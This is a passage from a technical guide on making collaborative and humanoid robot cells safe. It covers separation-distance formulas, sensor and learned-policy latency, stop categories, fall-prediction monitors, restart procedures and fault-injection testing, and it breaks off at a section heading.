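*K* is the person's speed and *T* is the overall response time, so the first term corresponds to *S*_h. *D*_DS, formerly written as *C*, is the distance a body part can reach past the safeguard before triggering it. *Z* combines allowances for measurement errors and other factors, such as weakening brakes.

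ISO defines *T* as ending when the system has achieved "the intended risk reduction", which may be before the machine stops moving. If a builder's risk assessment shows that the arm is safe at a lower speed, *T* can end when the arm slows to that speed. The builder then has to prove that this speed is safe for any body part the arm could hit.

The edition also adds a term for a hazard that moves towards the person:

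*S*_M = *v*₀*T* − (*d*/2)*t*_m² + (*a*/2)*t*_c²

Here *v*₀ is the machine's initial speed, *d* is its braking rate, *t*_m is the braking time, *a* is its possible acceleration and *t*_c is the response time of the safety controls. In the cell with a 100 ms reaction time, *T* is 0.4 s and the arm brakes at 3.33 m/s². The first two terms give 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25 m, which equals the sum of *S*_r and *S*_s in the earlier table.

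The last part covers a machine that is still speeding up when the person appears. It is zero in this example because the calculation already uses the arm's top speed. It matters if the builder shortens the distance whenever the arm is moving slowly, because a learned policy could make the arm accelerate at any moment. At 5 m/s², an arm moving at 0.5 m/s would reach 1.0 m/s within the 100 ms reaction time and then need twice as long to stop.

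For many cells, *D*_DS makes the biggest difference, and it depends on the smallest object the sensor reliably detects. DGUV worked through examples for three sensors that monitor a volume around a robot, all with an overall response time of 0.3 s and a position error of 50 mm.

| Smallest object detected | What can reach in undetected | Reaching distance | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 mm | Hand and forearm | 0.388 m | 0.973 m |
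| 70 mm | Whole arm | 0.850 m | 1.450 m |
| 200 mm | Whole arm | 0.850 m | 1.580 m |

Walking accounts for only 0.48 m in each case. Improving detection from 70 to 55 mm shortens the required distance by almost half a metre, as much as cutting 0.3 s from the response time. The range from 40 to 55 mm is new in this edition. The 0.2 m allowed for *C*, *Z*_d and *Z*_r in the example cell is therefore realistic only for a sensor that reliably detects hands.

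A flat laser scanner near the floor can need 1.2 m to allow for an outstretched arm and a bent upper body, about 0.8 m more than the 55 mm three-dimensional sensor needs. At a combined approach speed of 2.6 m/s, the three-dimensional sensor could react 0.3 s later than the scanner and still need no more distance.

ISO put the separation distance for speed and separation monitoring into a mandatory annex of ISO 10218-2:2025, but that standard cites the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, and only the cited edition applies. A standard for a particular type of machine also takes precedence over a general one, so builders of robot cells should begin with the annex. They would still be wise to repeat the calculation with the 2024 edition of ISO 13855 and use the longer distance, since that edition covers moving hazards and reaching in more detail.

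### Weak points of the formula

In *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, Marvel and Norcross (2016) analysed and tested the ISO/TS 15066 formula for NIST, the American standards and measurement institute. They examined the input values as well as the equation. The inputs matter because the equation simply adds them, so an error in any of them directly affects the calculated distance.

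The stopping time is easy to get wrong because it depends on the arm's speed, load and posture. If a heavier part raises the stopping time in the cell from 0.3 to 0.4 s, the worker walks another 0.16 m and the arm travels another 0.05 m before it stops. A builder who measured the stopping time with an empty gripper would make the distance 21 cm too short. These figures also assume that the arm brakes steadily. If it keeps its full speed for the first 0.1 s and then brakes to a stop in 0.2 s, it travels 0.20 m instead of 0.15 m, although it still stops in 0.3 s.

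*Z*_d is a single number, but a sensor's error changes with distance, light and the person's posture, so a value measured at 2 m may be much too small at 5 m.

The calculation also assumes that the worker and the arm are moving straight toward each other. This makes the distance longer than necessary much of the time, when one of them is moving sideways or away. A system that measures both directions could allow a smaller gap, but safety would then also depend on those measurements being right. A reduction based on the person's direction is less certain than one based on the arm's, because a hand can change direction within a tenth of a second, while the arm's joint sensors and planned path show where it is going.

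### Four detectors on a real arm

Bricher and Müller measured most of these quantities for a KUKA arm that tightened three screws on an engine block while a person worked on the same block. The arm could move at up to 1.6 m/s. When the person came too close, the system slowed the arm to a speed that kept contact forces within the limits, instead of stopping it. The permitted speed was 50 mm/s near the head or lower legs, 100 mm/s near the hands, arms or chest, and 200 mm/s near the thighs.

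They compared four kinds of neural network. One draws a box around the person, one traces the body's outline, one estimates the positions of the joints, and one traces each body part separately. To measure the latency, they made the robot controller flash a light bulb in the camera's view. The vision computer had to detect the flash, process the image and signal the arm to slow down. Each measurement ended when the arm reached its lower speed, and the test ran for 300 s with each network.

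| Method | Longest latency | Distance walked in that time | Allowance for depth error | Time for the screwing task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box around the body | 370 ms | 0.59 m | 0.40 m | 24.84 ± 2.31 s |
| Outline of the body | 559 ms | 0.89 m | 0.33 m | 25.60 ± 0.41 s |
| Joint positions | 305 ms | 0.49 m | 0.21 m | 22.81 ± 1.17 s |
| Outline of each body part | 812 ms | 1.30 m | 0.15 m | 22.78 ± 0.37 s |
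| Laser scanner | not measured | – | – | 26.98 ± 0.59 s |
| No sensor, arm always slow | – | – | – | 35.08 ± 0.04 s |

The slowest network had the shortest average task time, 16% less than the laser scanner and 35% less than an arm that always moved slowly. It beat the joint-position network by only 0.03 s, far less than the variation between runs, so their task times were effectively equal. Bricher and Müller explain that the joint-position and box networks worked less well when something hid part of the body, which made the arm slow down more often. Lower latency therefore didn't shorten the task, because unsteady detection added back as much time as the lower latency saved.

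They attribute the scanner's longer task time to its large allowance for reaching. The permitted speeds may also explain part of the difference. With the scanner, the arm always slowed to 50 mm/s, while a system that recognised a hand as the nearest body part could let it move at 100 mm/s.

To find the position errors, Bricher and Müller compared the networks' output with motion-capture measurements of markers on the person's body. Besides the depth errors in the table, the two whole-body networks had errors of 35 cm or more across the image, and the box network's error reached 77 cm in one direction. The 77 cm figure is probably too high, because the network may have measured a different point on the body from the nearest marker. The other errors could be larger than they appear, because the markers had been placed where the networks first located each body part. The estimates also exclude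 people more than 6 m from the camera, where the depth error for some body parts exceeded half a metre.

Their latency figures can't go directly into the table for the example cell. The 812 ms already include the time the arm took to slow down, so adding the cell's stopping time would count part of the braking twice. They also left out *S*_s because their arm was not meant to stop, but it still moves while slowing. If it took 0.2 s to slow evenly from 1.6 to 0.1 m/s, it would travel 17 cm. Their *S*_r covers only the 3 ms needed to read the joint angles, or 5 mm, so neither term includes those 17 cm, and their distances are probably too short for a real cell.

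The experiment had one subject and one task, with ten runs per method and no statistical tests. The networks ran on an older graphics processor, an NVIDIA Titan RTX, so newer hardware should reduce the latencies. The box network didn't detect the person in some postures, and faster hardware would not solve that. The study is good evidence that a camera can save time in a task like this, but it doesn't establish a safe distance for any of the four networks.

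### What a large learned policy does to the budget

A policy that controls the arm directly adds its own delay. Its computing time depends on the size of the model, the number of camera images and the computer, so the builder has to measure it on the hardware that the cell will use. If computing takes 100 ms, a policy that produces one position at a time delivers only ten a second, too few for an arm that needs 20.

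To keep the arm moving smoothly, developers have the policy plan a batch of steps, often called an action chunk. The arm carries out some of them while the policy computes the next batch from a new image. But the steps in each batch don't account for anything that happened after the image used to plan them was taken.

With eight steps per batch, the arm follows each plan for 400 ms. If a person appears just after the camera captures an image, the policy takes 100 ms to compute a plan that doesn't account for them, and the arm then follows that plan. The first movement that could account for them therefore starts after 500 ms. The table shows the separation distance the cell would need if the worker's safety depended on this loop, excluding any further delay in the arm's controller.

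| Steps carried out per batch | Duration of the steps | Longest delay | Separation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 200 ms | 300 ms | 1.61 m |
| 8 | 400 ms | 500 ms | 2.13 m |
| 16 | 800 ms | 900 ms | 3.17 m |

The arm receives 20 positions a second in all three cases, so a high command rate is not evidence that a robot reacts quickly. Reaction time depends on how often the robot uses a new image and how old that image is by the time the arm moves.

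Running the model on a remote computer adds the time needed to send images and return the plan. If this takes 50 ms, each distance in the table grows by 13 cm. Occasional long delays are a bigger problem than the average delay, because an ordinary network doesn't guarantee a maximum. If the connection fails for a second, the arm either runs out of planned steps and has to wait, or continues with a plan based on an image more than a second old. A longer batch of planned steps keeps the arm working through the interruption, but it also lets the arm move for longer without new information.

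Task success can hide such delays. Yu and colleagues' unprotected policy, for example, still completed most of its tasks with late images. An old image is often good enough for picking up cups and screws, because they stay where they are, but it is much less useful for avoiding a moving hand.

A faster computer would help, but there is still reason to keep the policy out of the safety function, because it can choose the wrong action. The policies in *HRIBench* often failed to give way to a person even when the images they received showed the intrusion, and a policy that keeps moving the robot towards a worker is no safer for reacting within 50 ms.

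### Which loop may be slow

In the example cell, three loops run in parallel at different speeds. Their delays are calculated above, with an assumed 100 ms for a scanner that needs two scans. That 100 ms includes the scanner's controller and the start of braking.

| Loop | Task | Longest delay | Effect of a longer delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | Choose the next movements | 500 ms | The work takes longer |
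| Depth camera and speed filter | Slow the arm smoothly as someone approaches | 300 ms | The scanner has to stop the arm more often |
| Scanner and safety controller | Stop the arm in time | 100 ms | The arm can hit someone |

The loop from detecting a person to braking must take no longer than the delay the builder used to calculate the separation distance. The policy can be slower, and so can a model that only checks whether the task is progressing.

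This division works only if the fast loop never waits for a slow one. The scanner's signal should not pass through the computer that runs the policy, or share a network connection with camera images that could block it. The policy must not be able to delay or cancel a stop. After a stop, the controller should delete the steps left in the batch, because the policy planned them for a scene that has since changed.

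Despite its short delay, the scanner needs a large field because it monitors only a plane near the floor. A fixed field extends 1.84 m beyond the robot arm's reach (0.64 m for the worker's walking and 1.2 m for their reaching), before any allowance for measurement errors. A worker waiting at the bench for a part is inside that field, so the arm can move at 1.0 m/s only while the worker is farther away. The builder has to plan the handover at a speed that is safe on contact.

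## Choosing a reaction that is safe to carry out

A robot can react in time and still hurt someone. An arm that loses power may drop the part it is holding, and an arm that backs away from one worker may hit another. The builder has six main reactions to choose from, and each depends on different components.

| Reaction | What has to keep working | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the power at once | The brakes | The arm leaves its path or drops its load |
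| Brake, then cut the power | Motors and controller until standstill | The arm keeps moving if the braking fails |
| Stop with the power on | Motors, controller and a monitor of the standstill | The arm moves again because of a fault |
| Slow down | Speed control and the sensor that detects the person | The person reaches an arm that is still moving |
| Retreat | All of these, plus information about the space behind the arm | The arm hits someone else |
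| Hand over to a fallback controller | Whatever that controller uses | It takes over too late to succeed |

Cutting the power works even if the main computer has crashed, while a retreat needs much more of the system to be working. Builders therefore usually keep a power cut as a fallback if a gentler reaction fails. This fallback is an option for a fixed arm but not for a balancing robot.

### The three stop categories

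The first three reactions are the stop categories of IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines.

Category 0 cuts the power immediately. The joints keep turning by inertia, so the brakes have to engage at the same moment, as Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Subfunction* explains. Each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm can leave its programmed path, Universal Robots' *Glossary* warns. A gripper that would have passed 5 cm from the worker's hand might hit it. Rainbow Robotics' *Stop Category* advises against this stop unless it is unavoidable, because it can wear out the brakes.

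In a category 1 stop, the motors brake the arm along its path, and the power goes off once the arm stands still. Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ* assigns this category to the red emergency stop button. The stop's weak point is the braking phase, which Schneider Electric's *Definitions* describes as not safety-relevant in itself. If only the power cut is safety-rated and it comes after a fixed 0.5 s, a braking failure could let the example cell's arm travel 0.5 m at full speed before the brakes engage. The builder has to allow for that distance or have the safety controller cut the power as soon as the arm fails to slow down quickly enough.

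A category 2 stop halts the arm but leaves the power on. *Stop Category*, from the sensor maker wenglor, rules it out for shutdown in the event of danger, but Universal Robots uses it when a scanner or light curtain triggers a stop, and rates that function PL d. They probably differ because Universal Robots' safety system checks that the arm stays still, and switches to category 1 or 0 if it detects a fault or a violated limit. Without such a check, a powered arm could move into a person who had relied on the stop.

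### Four dangers in the example cell

When a worker walks towards the arm, it can usually slow down first, then make a category 2 stop if they keep coming. Work can resume quickly after this kind of stop. Backing away helps little, because moving back 0.4 m delays contact with someone walking at 1.6 m/s by only a quarter of a second. It also moves the arm into space where a second worker may be standing.

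If the arm has trapped a hand against the bench, it should stop and then back off slightly. None of the stop categories releases the hand, because brakes hold an arm in place as firmly as motors do. ISO/TS 15066 gives the hand a stiffness of 75 N/mm, so clamping at the 140 N limit compresses it by less than 2 mm, and backing off by a centimetre is enough to free it. A longer movement could trap something else. If the power is already off, a colleague has to move the joints by hand. The builder should provide a way to do this, let workers practise it, and make sure that releasing a brake doesn't let the arm sink onto the hand.

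With a heavy load, the safest reaction depends on the gripper as well as the arm. Techman Robot's *Safety Manual* warns that an emergency stop cuts power to the tool, which may then drop the workpiece. A gripper held closed by a spring avoids this. Hard braking can also pull a part loose. Holding a 10 kg part, which weighs 98 N, takes about 104 N if the arm stops from 1.0 m/s in 0.3 s, but 140 N if it stops in 0.1 s. A category 1 stop with a gripper that holds without power is normally the best choice.

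The right reaction to a lost sensor depends on what the sensor was protecting. If the laser scanner fails, the arm has to stop at once because nothing else reliably detects the worker's legs. If only the depth camera fails, the scanner still protects the area, so the arm could slow down enough to make contact safe and put the part on a tray at a fixed position. Without the camera, it should not try to dodge people.

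A robot can also lose contact with the computer or person controlling it. Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* describes a humanoid that lay on the floor thrashing its arms and legs in August 2026 after reportedly losing its remote connection. Staff struggled to shut it down. Only a video and second-hand reports support this account, but any robot that depends on a radio link needs a reaction it can carry out when that link fails.

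### Why a balancing robot needs power to stop

A humanoid's motors hold up its knees and hips, so it collapses if they lose power. Locking the joints would not be enough, because a walking robot's centre of mass is often ahead of its feet, and a rigid robot in that position topples. A simple pendulum model shows how quickly. If the centre of mass is at height *h* and starts at rest a distance *x*₀ beyond the edge of the foot, that distance grows as

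*x*(*t*) = *x*₀ cosh(*t*/*τ*), with *τ* = √(*h*/*g*)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For *h* = 0.9 m, *τ* is 0.30 s. A distance of 2 cm grows to about 5 cm in half a second and 27 cm in a second.

To stop walking, the robot has to catch itself with a step. In the same model, the foot must land a distance *vτ* ahead of the centre of mass, which is 30 cm at a walking speed *v* of 1.0 m/s. The robot therefore needs a working balance controller, working motors and enough free floor for its foot. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* points out that the fall after a power cut may be more dangerous than whatever made the stop necessary.

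Agility Robotics connected an earlier version of its Digit robot to an external safety controller, but communication problems then made the robot fall, according to the company's *Built for the Real World*. The company later put a safety controller inside the robot and added a category 1 stop, which brings Digit to a controlled standstill before the power goes off. Agility still kept every deployed robot behind barriers.

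Digit 5 can steer around a person, stop or sit down. Agility's technology chief says the choice depends on what sort of human presence the robot detects (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). Sitting down takes time and space, but it lowers the heavy upper body under control. A seated robot should also need less power to hold its position than a standing one, which makes sitting a good minimal risk condition, the stable state that a fallback controller is meant to reach.

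### The states from which a robot can still stop

An emergency stop can come at any moment, including when the robot is on one foot or has its hands inside a shelf. The builder therefore needs to know from which states the fallback controller would succeed. A state here includes the robot's position, joint angles and speeds. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, define the chance of success as

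*V*(*x*) = Pr(the robot reaches the minimal risk condition within *T*_max and stays safe on the way | the fallback controller takes over in state *x*)

"Safe" means that the robot doesn't fall, hit anything it shouldn't or exceed its joint limits. The safe-stoppable envelope is the set of states for which *V*(*x*) is at least *α*, a level the builder chooses. With *α* = 0.95, the envelope contains only the states from which the controller succeeds at least 95% of the time.

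The envelope is specific to one fallback controller in one setting. A better controller enlarges it, and a crate in the robot's way can shrink it even if the robot and its software stay the same.

### How PRISM learns the envelope

Nobody can calculate this envelope exactly for a robot with dozens of joints, and testing thousands of stops on real hardware would destroy it. Sun and colleagues, who work at Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens, instead trained a neural network on simulated stops. They published the method, called PRISM, in March 2026. It works as follows:

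1. The robot performs its normal task, and the researchers record its states.
2. A simulator starts from a recorded state and lets the fallback controller take over. The state gets the label "stoppable" if the robot reaches its final posture without falling or colliding, and "unstoppable" otherwise.
3. The network learns to predict the label from the state. Each simulated stop gives only a yes or no, but training on many similar states teaches the network a probability.
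4. The researchers check the network on a fixed set of labelled states and find where its errors are largest, typically near the boundary of the envelope.
5. They record new runs, simulate many stops in those difficult parts and few elsewhere, and train the network again.

The robot was a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 powered joints. It had to take an object from a conveyor cart, walk to another area and put the object down. The fallback controller brought the robot to an upright stance with both feet on the floor and its arms in a set position. This controller had no information about the cart or anything else nearby.

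When Sun and colleagues sampled states evenly across the simulated task, 28–29% were unstoppable, meaning that an emergency stop would have ended in a collision or a fall. In most of these cases the legs stood still while the upper body hit something, and the danger peaked as the robot picked up the object or put it down. The main problem was therefore arm movement without regard for the surroundings, rather than poor balance. A fallback controller that first withdrew the hands would probably make many of these states stoppable.

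Sun and colleagues propose that the monitor start the fallback controller when the predicted chance of success drops too low. But if the robot is already outside the envelope, stopping is likely to cause the collision that the monitor predicts. The alarm has to come before the robot leaves the envelope or trigger a different manoeuvre. Sun and colleagues suggest a recovery controller that brings the robot back into the envelope before it stops.

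### What PRISM achieved

For the test on real data, the researchers recorded 40 runs of the physical robot and used five of them only for testing. They projected virtual surroundings onto the scene with an augmented-reality headset, so the robot could have simulated collisions without real ones. The table compares PRISM with even sampling.

| Test data | Sampling | Training runs | Simulated stops | Stoppable states recognised | Unstoppable states recognised |
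|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | PRISM | 54 | 7,339 | 94.3% | 87.9% |
| Simulated | Even | 30 | 7,212 | 96.4% | 78.3% |
| Simulated | Even | 54 | 12,564 | 94.8% | 89.2% |
| Real | PRISM | 33 | 4,099 | 70.0% | 94.1% |
| Real | Even | 20 | 4,169 | 82.2% | 88.7% |
| Real | Even | 33 | 6,820 | 77.3% | 93.3% |

In simulation, PRISM recognised almost as many unstoppable states as sampling the same runs evenly did, with 42% fewer simulated stops. This reduction is useful because each label requires simulating a complete stop.

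On the real robot's data, PRISM missed 5.9% of unstoppable states and wrongly flagged 30% of stoppable ones. Suppose 350 of 1,000 states are unstoppable, about the same share as in the training data. The monitor would catch 329 of them and miss 21, but it would also raise 195 false alarms, so more than a third of its alarms would be false. Sun and colleagues regard this caution as desirable because a fall is worse than an unnecessary stop, but that many false alarms might be impractical in a factory.

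PRISM beat even sampling of the same 33 real runs by only 0.8 percentage points on unstoppable states, and did 7.3 points worse on stoppable ones. Five runs is also a small sample, because successive states within a run are much alike. More importantly, the labels for the real runs apparently came from simulated stops too. The 94.1% therefore measures how well the monitor predicts the outcome of a simulated stop from a real state, and a physical robot might fall where the simulated one stays upright.

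### Moving the threshold and changing the floor

The builder can make the monitor more or less cautious by moving its threshold. Sun and colleagues tested this in simulation. The last two columns of the table apply their error rates to 1,000 states, of which 300 are unstoppable.

| Threshold | Stoppable states recognised | Unstoppable states recognised | False alarms | Missed unstoppable states |
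|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 62.1% | 99.4% | 266 | 2 |
| 0.51 | 88.3% | 96.5% | 82 | 11 |
| 0.53 | 93.6% | 94.1% | 45 | 18 |
| 0.57 | 98.9% | 81.5% | 8 | 55 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.53 to 0.47 prevents 16 misses but adds 221 false alarms. The whole trade-off falls within a threshold range of 0.1, so a small shift in the network's scores could undo a carefully chosen setting. Sun and colleagues claim that recognising over 99% satisfies SIL 2, although SIL levels limit dangerous failures per hour rather than the percentage recognised.

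A higher *α* is more cautious in the definition of the envelope, but a lower threshold is more cautious in the test. This makes sense only if the network's score measures danger instead of success. A builder who overlooked this difference could move the threshold the wrong way.

The monitor performed well under simulated changes in joint damping and motor control, but not on a floor with more grip. With friction above the normal range, it detected 74.7% of unstoppable states instead of 88.8%. Unstoppable states also rose from 30.5% to 36.8% of all states. Together, these changes raised the unstoppable states that the monitor missed from about 3% of all states to 9%.

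Sun and colleagues explain that a robot's feet normally slip a little during a hard stop, which uses up some of its momentum. If the feet grip too well, the robot tips over their edge instead. A rubber mat meant to stop people slipping could therefore make a fall more likely and harder for the monitor to predict. The builder should measure the friction of every floor the robot will use and include the full range of values in the simulation.

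### Predicting falls during any task

In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (October 2026), Feng, Singh and colleagues from Stanford University and Amazon present a monitor that estimates whether a balancing controller could bring the robot to an upright standstill within three seconds. They also used a Unitree G1. Unlike PRISM, which learns one task in one place and takes collisions into account, this monitor should work with any walking task but ignores collisions.

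Training data for such a general monitor are hard to find. Normal walking rarely produces states in which the robot can only just avoid a fall, and placing a simulated robot directly into an arbitrary posture can push its feet through the floor and corrupt the physics. Feng and colleagues therefore trained a second controller, the explorer, to seek out unfamiliar states by altering the hip movements and pushing the torso with up to 50 N. The explorer avoids states that the monitor already confidently classifies as unrecoverable. The balancing controller then takes over from each new state, and the result becomes training data.

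After 30 rounds, which took about six hours, the monitor recognised 89% of recoverable states in a test with strong pushes, up from 67% at the start. As a precaution, it treats any state on which it still has no data as unrecoverable.

Feng and colleagues then let the monitor switch a simulated walking robot to the balancing controller. They ran 4,096 trials for each push setting, once with a healthy walking controller and once with one degraded by sensor noise and blackouts.

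| Walking controller | Longest push | Falls without monitor | Falls with monitor | Runs in which the monitor intervened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Healthy | 0.30 s | 12.2% | 8.9% | 20.2% |
| Degraded | None | 35.0% | 10.6% | 93.3% |
| Degraded | 0.30 s | 47.8% | 20.8% | 94.8% |

The monitor never interrupted healthy, undisturbed walking, whereas PRISM raised false alarms, though the tests are too different for a direct comparison. But it prevented only about a quarter of the falls after the strongest pushes, which shows that preventing a fall is harder than predicting one. With the degraded controller, the monitor prevented many more falls, mainly by interrupting almost every run.

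In the hardest test, the monitor predicted a fall with high confidence an average of 0.58 s before the torso hit the ground. Someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.93 m in that time, but a person who first has to notice the fall will not get that far. The warning is more useful to the robot, which could fold its legs or turn away from a person, though Feng and colleagues did not test such a reaction. They showed the monitor working on a real G1 but gave no error rates on that robot. They also state that its predictions are uncalibrated, so a predicted 10% risk may not mean one fall in ten.

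### Designing the robot to fall less often or less dangerously

A wheeled base removes most of the balancing problem. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* describes robots from Dexmate that have long arms on a wheeled base, with the battery and electronics at the bottom. A co-founder says that such a robot "will not fall". That is true only within limits, because any vehicle tips forward if it brakes harder than

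*a* = *gb*/*h*

where *b* is the horizontal distance from the centre of mass to the front wheels. If *b* is 0.25 m and *h* is 0.6 m, the limit is 4.1 m/s². Lifting a heavy box to a high shelf might raise *h* to 0.9 m and lower the limit to 2.7 m/s². The robot then has to drive more slowly while its arms are up, because it needs a gentler stop. For flat factory floors this is still a much easier problem than walking.

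A lighter robot releases proportionally less energy when it falls from the same height. Over the 0.9 m drop assumed earlier for Digit 5, Neura Robotics' 80 kg two-legged 4NE1 would release about 700 joules, compared with Digit 5's 1,100. But customers want robots that can lift more, which makes the robots heavier. techAU reports that Digit 5 carries 40% more than its predecessor.

If a fall is unavoidable, the robot can at least control where it lands. Neura's founder told Mint that when a knee joint stops responding, for example, the 4NE1 first tries to regain its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself. A rigid robot 1.8 m tall can hit anyone within about 1.8 m as it topples, while one that folds up lands close to its own feet. Bending the joints against the motors also absorbs some of the fall's energy. The idea is sound, but measurements, not just the founder's description, are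 needed to show how reliably it works with a failed joint. People would also still have to keep out of the space directly around the robot.

### Restarting after a stop

After a robot stops, people often have to move closer to it to free a part, clean a sensor or help a colleague. The restart can then be more dangerous than the event that caused the stop. OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, lists an accident in which a robot completed an automated cycle and pinned a worker against a guardrail. An arm that resumes its cycle by itself could do the same to anyone who has stepped in to help.

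Universal Robots allows either an automatic or a manual restart after a scanner or light curtain stops the robot. An automatic restart is safe only if the sensors would detect a person anywhere in the danger zone. A light curtain at an entrance doesn't detect someone who is already inside, because it clears as soon as they have walked through it. In the example cell, a worker who climbs onto the bench to reach a jammed part can also go undetected. Their legs leave the scanner's plane, so the field clears and the arm starts moving towards them.

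In the example cell, the arm can reasonably resume slowly by itself after a brief stop when someone crosses the edge of the scanner's field, provided that nobody can get past the field undetected. After a contact, an emergency stop or the loss of a safety sensor, a trained person should have to reset the system. The reset button should be outside the arm's reach, where the person pressing it can see the whole danger zone. Pressing it should only permit a restart, and a separate command should start the movement. The learned policy must not be able to reset the system or give the start command.

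Before pressing the button, that person should check that:

- they know what caused the stop and have corrected it;
- nobody is within the arm's reach, including anyone kneeling or hidden behind the bin;
- the gripper is empty or holds its part securely;
- the sensors work and the controller has deleted the old plan;
- the first movement will be slow and lead away from places where it could trap someone.

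Techman Robot's manual likewise requires people to stay out of reach and someone to unload the tool before the arm recovers from an emergency stop. The arm can move during recovery because its joints may have to calibrate their positions, for which the manual specifies at least 5 degrees of clear space. On an arm that reaches 0.8 m, turning the base by 5 degrees moves the gripper 7 cm, enough to crush a hand resting beside it. A humanoid that sat down to stop also has to get up again, so it should first check that it has room and that its balance controller works.

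The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 requires a safety-rated interlock against unintended starts and restarts, which the 2011 edition did not explicitly demand. It also allows only one source of commands at a time, so a remote computer cannot start the arm while a worker is using the handheld control panel. Universal Robots plans to have its arms certified to the new edition by January 2027, but arms sold under the old one remain in use. The builder of a cell with an older arm should therefore put the restart interlock into the cell's own safety controller.

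## Testing whether the system is safe enough

So far, the example cell relies on calculated delays, data-sheet values and assumptions about how each part will react. Before anyone works beside the arm, the builder has to check them in the finished cell. A sensible order is:

1. Measure the longest delay and stopping distance, with the arm at top speed, carrying its heaviest part and stretched out as far as the task allows.
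2. Test every condition in the table of sensor weaknesses, such as low sun and a kneeling worker.
3. Inject faults one at a time, such as frozen images and lost messages.
4. Combine conditions and faults.
5. Run supervised trials with the people who will use the cell.

A bad early result can make later tests worthless. If the arm takes 0.4 s to stop instead of 0.3 s, the scanner's field is too small, and the builder has to enlarge it before testing anything else. The builder also has to repeat the tests for each field the scanner can switch to. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) found that this effort discourages changes. It showed that one factory could shorten a cell's safety distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m, but the companies in the study were reluctant to alter a safety concept that had already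 passed its acceptance tests.

Before each test, the builder should decide what counts as a pass, and should judge danger separately from task success. Suh and colleagues tested a real robot arm with its fixed camera blacked out. In two of the nine trials the arm completed, it also touched something other than its target.

### Testing without putting people at risk

Nobody should be within the arm's reach during the first four steps. To test the scanner, the builder can push a dummy leg covered in dark cloth into the field at walking speed and film how far the arm travels before it stops. A person-detecting network is harder to test because it may respond differently to a mannequin than to a person. The builder can instead lock the arm, record workers as they kneel, lean and reach, and check whether the network detects them.

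Contact tests need a force gauge with a spring about as stiff as the body part being tested, and a film that records pressure. A 2018 technical report from the American robotics association RIA describes such measurements for both clamping and brief impacts. It warns that a force-limited robot is not safe "out of the box", because it is only one component of the application. Builders have to measure with the actual gripper and workpiece, wherever the arm could trap a hand. A companion RIA report on testing separation distances is listed as under development, so builders may have to devise and document their own test method.

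In the supervised trials, the arm should start slowly, at perhaps 0.25 m/s. An observer with a stop button is useful but cannot replace the automatic protection. If the observer takes 0.7 s to press the button, an arm moving at 1.0 m/s travels 70 cm before it begins to brake.

### Injecting faults

Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose to see how the system reacts. These tests would suit the example cell:

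| Fault | How to cause it | Required reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen image | Resend the last image with new timestamps | The arm slows to a speed that is safe on contact |
| Lost messages | Unplug the camera while the arm is moving | The controller's timer stops the arm |
| Wrong depth | Add 0.4 m to every camera distance | The comparison with the scanner fails and the arm slows |
| Shifted calibration | Turn the camera by 2°, which moves a point 2 m away by 7 cm | The distance allowance covers the error, or a check rejects the camera |
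| Dangerous command | Order the arm past its position and speed limits | The safety controller stops the arm |
| Scanner failure | Disconnect the scanner | The arm stops at once |

The allowance for calibration must cover ordinary errors as well as the injected one. In *Monitoring RAS operation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues repeated the calibration of an overhead camera five times and found that the resulting positions had a standard deviation of 5 cm. To cover 99.7% of such errors, they would enlarge the area around each person by 15 cm. They also warn against using their neural network as a cell's only safety system.

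An injected fault can be milder than the real one. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a benchmark for learned policies, adds errors to the arm position reported to the policy but leaves the motor controller's reading intact. A faulty joint encoder would corrupt both readings, so the test understates the danger. For the same reason, unplugging a cable is usually a better test than deleting messages in software.

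The effect of a fault also depends on when it occurs. In Suh and colleagues' simulations, one policy pressed hard on something in 36% of runs when the wrist camera froze at the start, but in only 2% when it froze after the gripper had closed. The builder should therefore inject each fault during the approach, the grip and the handover.

### What fault-injection studies have found

In their drilling and welding simulations, Ma and colleagues randomly varied the workpiece, the positions of the two motionless hands, and the size, duration and starting time of a single fault in one joint sensor for each run. The fault was a constant error in 50 runs of each task and noise in another 50.

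| Fault | Task | Recorded samples | Samples with a fault | Samples with the tool within 20 cm of a hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant error | Welding | 107,138 | 13,301 | 1,402 |
| Constant error | Drilling | 102,682 | 13,564 | 1,092 |
| Noise | Welding | 86,705 | 14,187 | 0 |
| Noise | Drilling | 86,415 | 12,690 | 0 |

A constant error often made the arm accelerate unexpectedly towards a hand, sometimes only after a delay. A test should therefore continue for a while after the fault ends.

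The last column counts samples rather than accidents, and Ma and colleagues do not report how many runs were dangerous. Sample and accident counts can differ greatly. In *Alpha* (2026), another simulated fault-injection study, 124 recorded violations came from two incidents. The hands in Ma and colleagues' experiment never moved, so it provides little evidence about what happens when a worker reaches towards the arm. The experiment is good evidence that a steady sensor error can be more dangerous than an obvious one, but it does not provide an accident rate.

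*EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested learned policies more broadly by injecting eight kinds of fault, including hidden objects, swapped instructions and delayed movements, into simulated manipulation tasks. Of 1,600 runs, 699 (44%) broke a safety requirement, and another 370 (23%) failed the task without breaking one. When one robot arm let go of an object before the other was ready to take it, all 200 runs broke a requirement. In a separate comparison, 82 runs completed the task but broke a safety requirement.

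Their software confirmed that the fault took effect in every run, but only 77% of runs reached the dangerous situation the fault was meant to create. A gripper fault, for example, tests little if the arm never picks anything up. A builder who counts such runs as passes will overestimate the cell's safety. The simulations contained no people, so the 44% is not an injury rate.

### Testing combinations

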